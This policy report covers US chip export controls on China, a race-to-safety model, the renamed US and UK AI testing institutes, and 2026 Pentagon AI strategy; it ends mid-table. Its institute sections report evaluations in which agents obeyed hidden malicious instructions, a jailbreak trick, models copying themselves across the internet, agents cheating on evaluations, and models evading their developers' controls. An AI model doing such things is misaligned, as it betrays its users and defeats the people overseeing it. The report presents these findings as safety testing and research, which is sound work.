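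The Federal Register set out conditions for the sales. Sellers must show that American customers have enough chips and that production for them won't suffer. They can ship no more than half as much of a product to China as they ship to American users. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep out military and other prohibited users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The testing requirement also helps the government collect its money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips arriving from Taiwan for testing would presumably be subject to a 25 per cent import tariff, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

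The administration argued that selling American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. This argument is reasonable when a buyer has no plans to replace its supplier, but China has had such plans for years. Its treatment of the H20 suggests that it will limit purchases whenever it thinks they threaten domestic chipmakers. If so, China can use H200s to train models while Huawei catches up. The volume cap limits the harm but still allows China to buy a lot of chips, up to half the number sold in the very large American market.

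### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting chips in a third country. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the advice. The provider shipped nothing to the customer, so there was no export to control. A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in Malaysia or Singapore that Nvidia could not legally have sent to China.

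BIS reversed that position in mid-November 2026. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or about twenty other restricted countries. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, which is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a little over a third of the 2,048 H800s that the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it used to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

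BIS counts data centres that share workloads as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading customers across them. A foreign operator that starts renting chips to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if the chips were installed years ago, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November. BIS exempted the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

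BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips already needed a licence, which numbered roughly 40 according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It considered the risk of chips being diverted from these five countries unusually high. Companies with American headquarters can still ship to their own sites there if the exporter reports it. The rule also formally cancelled most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This removed a safeguard against the theft of models trained on rented chips, even though the government was watching those chips more closely.

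In its announcement, BIS (2026) oddly described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split within the government. The timing was also awkward, because Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by The Vanguard USA.

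The legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer power over rented computing, but Congress had not passed it. WilmerHale reasonably asks why BIS wanted the bill if existing law was enough. A court might accept the part that covers the sale or transfer of a chip but reject a requirement that a foreign company get a licence for a service. Enforcement will depend on data centres finding out who owns their customers, which is hard when a Chinese company rents through an intermediary.

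Selling China H200s while restricting what it can rent still has some logic, because Chinese companies could rent newer chips abroad than the ones Trump had agreed to sell. Trump seemed keen to separate the most sophisticated chips from less advanced ones when he met Xi in Shenzhen that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But the rental controls also cover older chips, including those that China may now apply to buy.

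### The CHIPS Act

Export controls cost the government very little. BIS had a budget of about $191 million for all export controls in fiscal year 2024, and much of the cost fell on companies that lost sales. The expensive part of the policy was the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, two months before the first chip rule. It provided roughly $52 billion for the chip industry, including $39 billion for factory subsidies and about $11 billion for research. Sullivan boasted that this was more than the Manhattan Project had cost, after adjusting for inflation.

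The subsidies were meant to make America less dependent on factories in Taiwan. Congress also barred companies that took the money from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years.

The law also authorised a large increase in basic research spending, but Sullivan admitted that Congress still had to provide the money, and mostly it didn't. The factory subsidies were more secure because the act itself funded them. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, was producing 4-nanometre chips in Arizona by early 2025, though it had announced that factory in 2020, before the subsidies existed. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted unpaid grants to Intel into a government stake of about 10 per cent. US production will not soon replace Taiwan's, where TSMC keeps its newest production and most of its capacity.

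### What happened to Chinese chips and models

Chinese factories kept improving, but they did not produce many AI chips at first. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, which the 2022 rule was supposed to prevent. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei was planning much higher output for 2026. Huawei also relied partly on foreign manufacturing. Officials told CSIS that it had used other companies to get more than two million dies for its Ascend chips from TSMC, despite American restrictions. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring factories to presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless they can show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule made that presumption harder to overcome.

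Chip smuggling was substantial, but its scale is uncertain. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. American prosecutors provided firmer evidence on 8 December 2025, when they announced a case against a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. On the same day, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

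The gap between American and Chinese models was much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by four to fourteen months since 2023, with an average of seven. AISI's late 2026 finding of a four to seven month lag in cyber skills is near the lower end of that range. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the leading American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index. That comparison reflects everyday chat more than difficult work, where the differences are larger.

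The United States wanted the largest lead possible and has one of about half a year, but this doesn't show that the controls failed. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, and there is reason to think they would have been better. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. His company trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 update, so its success is better evidence that the threshold was badly drawn than that controls don't work. Developers can also learn from published research and from a rival's model outputs, which limits on chips don't prevent.

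The controls may have had more effect on how much AI China could use. Epoch found in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in its sample of large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. American companies had far more money to spend, so the controls can't explain the whole gap. A country with good models but few chips can run fewer copies of them, which could matter a great deal for cyberattacks or automated research.

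### China answers with minerals

China dominates the supply of several materials that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium, used in radar and power electronics, and germanium, used in infrared sensors. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS announced the high-bandwidth memory controls, China banned exports to the United States of both materials and of antimony, which is used in ammunition.

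Rare earths gave China its strongest leverage, because manufacturers use them in magnets for cars, missiles and drones. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China responded on 9 October with broad rare-earth controls, some of which applied to foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. At the end of the month, both governments suspended these measures for a year.

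China had shown that it could make Washington suspend an export control. This is a serious drawback of the American policy that Sullivan did not mention in his 2022 speech. It was also predictable, since exploiting another country's dependence invites retaliation in kind. China suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony too, but only until late November 2026. After the rental rule came out, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times, and its foreign ministry also opposed the rule, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026). The wider trade truce was due for renewal by 10 January 2027.

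### Lead, hostility and safety

Supporters of a larger American lead often defend it on safety grounds, arguing that a developer far ahead of its rivals can slow down and test its systems without being overtaken. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of this. Several developers compete to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit.

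The simplest case has two developers who know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by *d*. A developer scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely. The number *e* stands for hostility. When *e* is 0, a developer doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the developer considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

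*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *d*/*e*, capped at 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead (*d*) of 0.2 and hostility (*e*) of 0.5, the maximum is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The follower gets 0.2 from staying behind and at most 0.2 from overtaking, so it has nothing to gain by trying. If hostility falls to 0.25 and the lead stays the same, the maximum rises to 0.8.

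Chip controls could increase both the lead and hostility. If they increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and hostility stays at 0.5, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If hostility also rises to 0.75, safety is back at 0.4, and if hostility reaches 1, safety falls to 0.3. Controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase hostility. In the model, the lead is big enough once it (*d*) equals hostility (*e*), because the leader can then be as safe as possible, whereas Sullivan's aim had no such limit.

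Nobody can use this formula to judge the actual policy, because there is no accepted way to convert a seven-month lead into a value of *d* or a gallium ban into a value of *e*. The mineral controls and the angry reaction to the November rule suggest that hostility has risen, but China and the United States had many other reasons to distrust each other.

The model's assumptions are also very strong. The race happens once, there is a single winner, and the developers can't negotiate or check on each other. Capability is fixed from the start, so a follower that loses access to chips can't respond by building its own. The leader uses its whole advantage for safety because the model includes no other use for it, whereas a real company might use the time to release more products.

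The least realistic assumption for chip policy may be that each country is a single developer. Several American companies are at or near the frontier, and the leader's closest rival is often another American company. When it is, the *d* that limits the leader's safety is the gap between those two companies, and restricting chip sales to China does not widen that gap.

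## Government AI testing institutes in Washington and London, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the United States and Britain each set up a small public body to assess what finished AI models can do. Chip controls affect how many models China can train and run, but they don't give governments this information. Both bodies had "safety" in their names until the two governments removed the word in 2025. Critics concluded that competition had pushed safety aside, which is partly true in the United States and much less true in Britain.

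### Two institutes in one week

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce with a £100 million budget. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, its founding aim was to address risks ranging from bias and misinformation to complete loss of human control over AI.

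The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency that doesn't regulate companies. On 30 October, just before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. It required any company training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government about the training, its protections for the model's weights, and the results of its own safety tests. Few if any models had used that much computation. Biden also told agencies to write testing guidelines and to deal with discrimination, privacy and job losses.

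The institutes tested models only with the developers' agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release. That December the two institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. The American evaluators gave it 40 hacking puzzles that required exploiting software flaws. The model solved 45 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model they tried. The evaluators could report their results to OpenAI, but the company decided whether to release the model.

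### Who was to test for what

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which he signed on 24 October 2024, contained the fullest American plan for testing. It addressed rivalry as well as safety. Biden told intelligence agencies to protect American AI companies from foreign spies, and told the institute to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. The memorandum divided the testing by type of danger, and the last column of the table shows whether the institute's present mandate names each one.

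| Danger | Who was to test, October 2024 | Named in the institute's mandate, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Safety Institute, with the National Security Agency (NSA) for classified tests | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Safety Institute, with the Energy Department for classified tests | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | No |
| Models that act maliciously on their own or help build other dangerous models | Safety Institute | No |

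Nuclear testing went to the Energy Department because it runs the weapons laboratories and holds the secrets that an evaluator would need.

A companion framework barred national security agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. It also required them to keep a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons. It allowed other sensitive uses only after a risk assessment.

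### A revocation and two new names

Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything done under it. The institute stayed open because the Commerce Department had created it and could keep it. NSM-25 also remained in force for the time being. Before the change of administration, the Institute for Law & AI had noted that presidents often keep much of their predecessors' national security policy.

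Britain renamed its institute first. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that AISI would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better fitted its work on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

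Kyle's plans for testing covered more than foreign threats. In a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he promised to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also cited the International AI Safety Report, led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the dangers of AI systems that act without human direction.

The timing of Kyle's announcement made people suspicious, because three days earlier Vice President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Britain also had its own reasons. The new Labour government wanted AI companies to invest there, and it announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day as Kyle's announcement.

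The American change followed on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls "pro-innovation, pro-science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Yet he gave CAISI an almost entirely national security mandate. Its main tasks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American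 companies.

The White House gave CAISI more work in its AI Action Plan that July. The plan was mostly about building AI faster, with chapters on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, but it also made CAISI responsible for evaluating frontier models for national security risks and examining Chinese models for censorship and hidden vulnerabilities. It called for the Pentagon's research agency to lead research, with CAISI's help, on how to understand and control AI systems. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes another item, on preparing public agencies and private companies for AI failures that might disrupt critical services. Other instructions were plainly political, such as the one for NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

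### The 2024 memorandum no longer stands

Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, more than sixteen months after he revoked the executive order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which would include the framework of barred uses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum imposed "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

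Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, focused on whether a commercial model could help someone attack the country, while Trump's 2026 memorandum focused on whether the AI that soldiers and spies use will work when they need it. Trump required systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with "controllable" meaning that a system can be monitored and corrected. He also wanted contracts that would stop a supplier from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard testing methods. These provisions are closer to the testing chapter of the AI commission's 2021 report than to NSM-25.

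The public text doesn't mention CAISI or nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and Trump didn't address it to the commerce secretary. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so outsiders can't be sure that the old testing duties have ended. Some may also continue under other authority. On 2 June, Trump had separately signed an executive order on commercial models, which set up a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models' cyber capabilities, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

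The public limits on government use are looser. Trump barred agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little to existing law. The 2024 framework was useful mainly because it ruled out specific practices that an agency's lawyers might otherwise have defended. Officials had 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems and could have restored some of the old limits there. Human control over nuclear weapons doesn't depend on either memorandum alone, because Congress endorsed the principle in the defence act for fiscal year 2025.

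The administration was watching AI companies more closely while giving its own agencies more freedom, so readers' opposite impressions of the memorandum are compatible. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects to the memorandum in the title of its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) and considers the promises about civil liberties lip service. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two June directives together as more cautious than the free hand companies had in 2025.

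### Money, staff and a missing director

In autumn 2026, after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the official term, the American body changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties are still close to those Lutnick announced in 2025, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

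| | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founding mandate | Develop the science of AI safety, write guidelines, test frontier models by agreement | Test frontier models and study every kind of risk, from bias to loss of control |
| Present mandate | Voluntary tests for national security risks, voluntary standards, assessment of foreign models | Serious risks with security implications, including crime |
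| Yearly budget | $10 million to $15 million | About £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of Britain's | More than three times America's |
| Kept | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, loss of control |
| Added | Chinese models, foreign influence, standards for AI agents, help with federal purchasing | Criminal misuse, closer work with defence and intelligence bodies |
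| Dropped | Fairness and "responsible AI"; loss of control is no longer named | Bias and freedom of speech |

Published figures for the American budget differ. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, gives about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It puts the British budget at almost six times that amount. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

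By either count, CAISI's annual budget is less than a tenth of the 2024 budget for export controls. NIST lists a single award of $500 million from the Commerce Department's chip programme to one company, SandboxAQ, which is at least thirty times CAISI's annual budget. The institute's funding was already small before it was renamed. Congress allowed the Safety Institute only $10 million in fiscal year 2024, when Biden was president.

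Leadership has been a worse problem. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

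CAISI also has little say in decisions. Transformer found that it was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though its staff seem to have tested the model days earlier. No federal agency or company has to follow its advice. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director.

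### What they tested under the new names

CAISI is best known for its work on Chinese models. At the end of September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American ones. The American models did better, particularly at software engineering and cyber tasks. To test how easily an attacker could take over an AI agent, the evaluators gave agents a routine job and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. When the evaluators used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

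Part of the evaluation was ordinary safety testing. A company that plans to let an AI agent read its email ought to know how easily an outsider can hijack the agent, whichever country the model comes from. Other parts, such as the price comparison, were more useful for selling American models abroad. CAISI went on to evaluate two more Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June.

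CAISI kept testing American models too. In September 2025 OpenAI credited it with finding two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. In May, Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that evaluators could measure capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allowed tests before and after release, including in classified settings. An interagency group that the Safety Institute founded in 2024 to test for security risks has kept growing, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

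The public sees much less of this work now. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing assessments of models, Transformer reported. In August members of Congress began asking why. CAISI has not stopped publishing research altogether, although the Associated Press says it has. In late November CAISI's website still carried the GLM-5.2 assessment and a post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. NIST had also listed new guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, which must date from the autumn because it uses the term "super intelligence". But outsiders lack a regular public account of how the leading American models perform.

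AISI often publishes such results, including those from its hardened test network in December 2026. In December 2025, it reported that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from around 10 per cent in early 2024. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, so the comparison reflects the institutes' visible results more than their skill.

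The British institute also kept working on loss of control. It used simplified tests to check whether models had the skills to copy themselves across the internet, and found that their success rate rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI did not find models trying to escape on their own. In July 2025, five months after its change of name, it launched a fund with several partners for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. The fund was worth about £15 million, more than CAISI's yearly budget.

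### Did rivalry displace safety work?

Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argues that the American change of name marks a move from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's statement strongly supports this view.

The order of events doesn't fit well with the argument that rivalry changed Washington's approach to testing. The United States had treated China as its main long-term rival for years before it founded the Safety Institute, and had imposed the first chip controls a year earlier. Biden's NSM-25 combined competition with China and the most detailed testing plan either country had produced. Rivalry also gave officials a reason to test, because a country with enemies has to worry about models that can help with cyberattacks. Washington changed its approach after the 2024 election,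 while the rivalry stayed much the same.

Most of the subjects that officials deliberately dropped had little to do with China. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had told its outside research partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and to work harder on reducing "ideological bias". These instructions came out of an American political quarrel about censorship and diversity. Britain had dropped bias and free speech as subjects a month earlier, probably in part to avoid the same quarrel.

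Rivalry has had a clearer effect on how CAISI spends its time and what it shows the public. Its staff have assessed a series of Chinese models, and its mandate includes ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. It has also taken on practical work with a competitive purpose. NIST officials presented agent security and American leadership as one project in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from early 2026. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) describes an agreement to help agencies judge the AI tools they buy. CAISI has so few staff that work on Chinese models and purchasing guides leaves less time for other tasks. Outsiders can't tell how much safety work this has displaced, because CAISI doesn't publish how it divides its staff between tasks.

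Britain also adopted the word "security" and built closer ties with its intelligence agencies and defence scientists, yet it spends several times as much as the United States and still studies loss of control over AI. A security mandate evidently allows that research if a government wants it done.

### What a security mandate protects

Supporters of the change can argue that it saved the American institute. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office, and a body known mainly for work on fairness and misinformation might well have been closed too. Testing AI for bioweapons risks has support in both parties. In February 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill to give CAISI a basis in law (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). A House committee approved a similar bill on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security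 center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The House version would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most House rules allowed, though some supporters wanted closer to $100 million.

The mandate has done more to keep the institute open than to protect its independence, and it didn't save Burns's job or the published assessments. Secrecy is also easier to justify when a subject counts as national security. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the national security framing favours executive discretion and crowds out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Some people quoted in the same report hope that being closer to Trump will bring the centre influence and money. It may, but an evaluator that answers to the White House will find it harder to publish a result the White House dislikes. The Federation of American Scientists'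 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to take high-stakes AI results on faith, but that is hard to avoid if the evidence stays private.

### Harms with no foreign opponent

Critics of a security mandate also worry about dangers that don't come from an enemy. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, warns in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own, so putting them into defence systems can create new threats.

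Loss of control is the hardest case to measure. Someone has to measure how safe a developer's AI system is, whereas the simple model of an AI race discussed earlier assumes that each developer chooses a level of safety and knows what it is. The usual security test measures only part of that safety. It can show that a system is able to break into a company's network, which matters whether a foreign spy gives the order or the system starts by itself, but it can't show how often the system would start by itself. To find that out, evaluators have to give the system ordinary work, leave its normal safeguards on, and look for actions nobody requested.

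Testing of AI agents is still immature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that evaluators have tended to check only an agent's final result, such as whether it booked the right flight. An agent can get the right result and still do something harmful along the way, so evaluators need to examine every step. CAISI's work on agents that cheat on tests is related, since a model that passes a test in an unintended way is also not doing what its users wanted.

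CAISI could do much more of this without a new mandate. In 2025 Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable" risks, which seemed at the time to exclude loss of control as too speculative. But in 2026 AI companies disclosed that their models had been involved in cyberattacks and had evaded the companies' controls, so loss of control now seems to qualify.

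## American defence strategy and AI spending in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued two strategies that seem to point in different directions. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI as if they were at war. Two weeks later he published a National Defense Strategy that put the American homeland first, described China more gently than the previous two strategies had, and mentioned AI once. Since 2014 American officials had usually justified military AI by pointing to China and Russia. In 2026 they pushed it harder while toning down their language about both countries. (The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War, although its legal name is still the Department of Defense.)

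### Three defence strategies

The Biden administration sent Congress a classified defence strategy in March 2022 and published a version of it that October, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had forced a rewrite. Officials released it with new reviews of nuclear weapons and missile defence because they wanted all three to guide the same budget, according to Lawfare. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, called China the "pacing threat", meaning the opponent against which American forces should measure themselves (Air & Space Forces Magazine). The strategy also listed the technologies the Pentagon meant to develop, including directed energy, hypersonics and quantum science (Federal Budget IQ's *National Defense Strategy Signals*).

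The table compares the rankings in the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), the Pentagon's 2022 fact sheet and the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026). Officials didn't number the 2018 priorities, so that column lists them in order of appearance. The counts in the last row come from DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026).

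| | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Long-term competition with China and Russia | Defend the homeland, mainly against the growing threat from China | Defend the homeland and American interests in the Western Hemisphere |
| Second | Deter North Korea and Iran | Deter strategic attacks on the United States and its allies | Deter China "through strength, not confrontation" |
| Third | Defeat terrorist threats | Deter aggression, by China first and then by Russia | Make allies carry more of the burden |
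| Fourth | Consolidate gains in Iraq and Afghanistan at lower cost | Build a resilient force and defence industry | Expand the defence industry |
| Russia | Equal priority with China | "Acute" threat | "Persistent but manageable" threat |
| References to technology | More than 20 | More than 70 | 1 |

The 2022 strategy also put the homeland first, but the Biden administration had Chinese attacks on American territory in mind. Hegseth kept missile defence, nuclear deterrence and cyber defence under this heading, and added sealing the border, fighting drug traffickers and guaranteeing access to Greenland and the Panama Canal. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* calls the focus on the Western Hemisphere probably the greatest change in the new strategy.

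Hegseth called China the most powerful state relative to the United States since the nineteenth century, and he kept the plan for a "denial defense" along the island chain that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Such a defense aims to deter an invasion by convincing the attacker that it would fail, rather than by threatening punishment afterwards. But he also wrote that the United States did not want to dominate, strangle or humiliate China, and he promised more contact between the two militaries.

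The public text doesn't mention Taiwan. In classified guidance from March 2025, the Pentagon had reportedly made a sudden Chinese seizure of the island, together with defending the homeland, its "sole pacing scenario". According to CSIS, internal arguments about China delayed the new strategy while Trump was negotiating over trade. The softer tone may therefore reflect the administration's intended message to Beijing more than its planners' fears.

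Hegseth wanted allies to take responsibility for the second war if the United States faced two at once. He asked them to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and related security, and to take the lead against Russia, Iran and North Korea with limited American help. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), an expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubted that this was really prioritisation, because Hegseth ranked the threats but implied that the United States could handle major and lesser ones together. The expert added that Hegseth didn't say what would happen if allies spent too little. The war on Iran began the following month, and the United States did much of the fighting.

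Deployments only partly match the new first priority. CSIS found that homeland missions used less than 1 per cent of American military personnel, even with troops on the southern border and in several cities. The United States committed more to the Caribbean, where by December 2025 it had 11,000 troops, about eight times the usual number, and roughly 38 per cent of the Navy's ships at sea.

### Pettyjohn's complaint

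Stacie Pettyjohn, who runs the defence programme at the think tank CNAS, criticised Hegseth's strategy for dropping hypersonic weapons, quantum technology and directed energy. She told DefenseScoop that it included AI only "for factories, not warfighting". A defence strategy is supposed to set priorities that direct investment, so in her view one that ignores technology gives up the innovation race. She also thought the administration was betting that America could make more weapons than China, which has more shipyards and factories and a larger industrial workforce.

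She is right about the text, and her point about production is a good one. But the Pentagon hadn't given up on AI, because Hegseth had set out his plans for it in a separate memorandum two weeks earlier. The drawback of this separation was that nobody had to explain in public which AI projects would help defend the Philippines and which would help stop drug smugglers. Hegseth wrote repeatedly in the memorandum of a race against "adversaries" without naming one, though a classified annex may do so. His approach resembles Powell's in 1990 more than Aspin's in 1993, since he wanted a general lead that did not depend on a particular enemy.

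### The AI strategy of 9 January

Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the AI strategy as one of three memoranda that Hegseth issued that day and promoted in a speech on 12 January. In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who had to report progress monthly.

- Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
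- Agent Network develops AI agents that help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
- Ender's Foundry builds simulations for training and for developing new tactics.
- Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant concerns deterrence, but its one-sentence description promises "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" and little that an outsider could check.
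- GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

The memorandum came with deadlines, counted from 9 January unless the table shows otherwise.

| Time allowed | Task |
|---|---|
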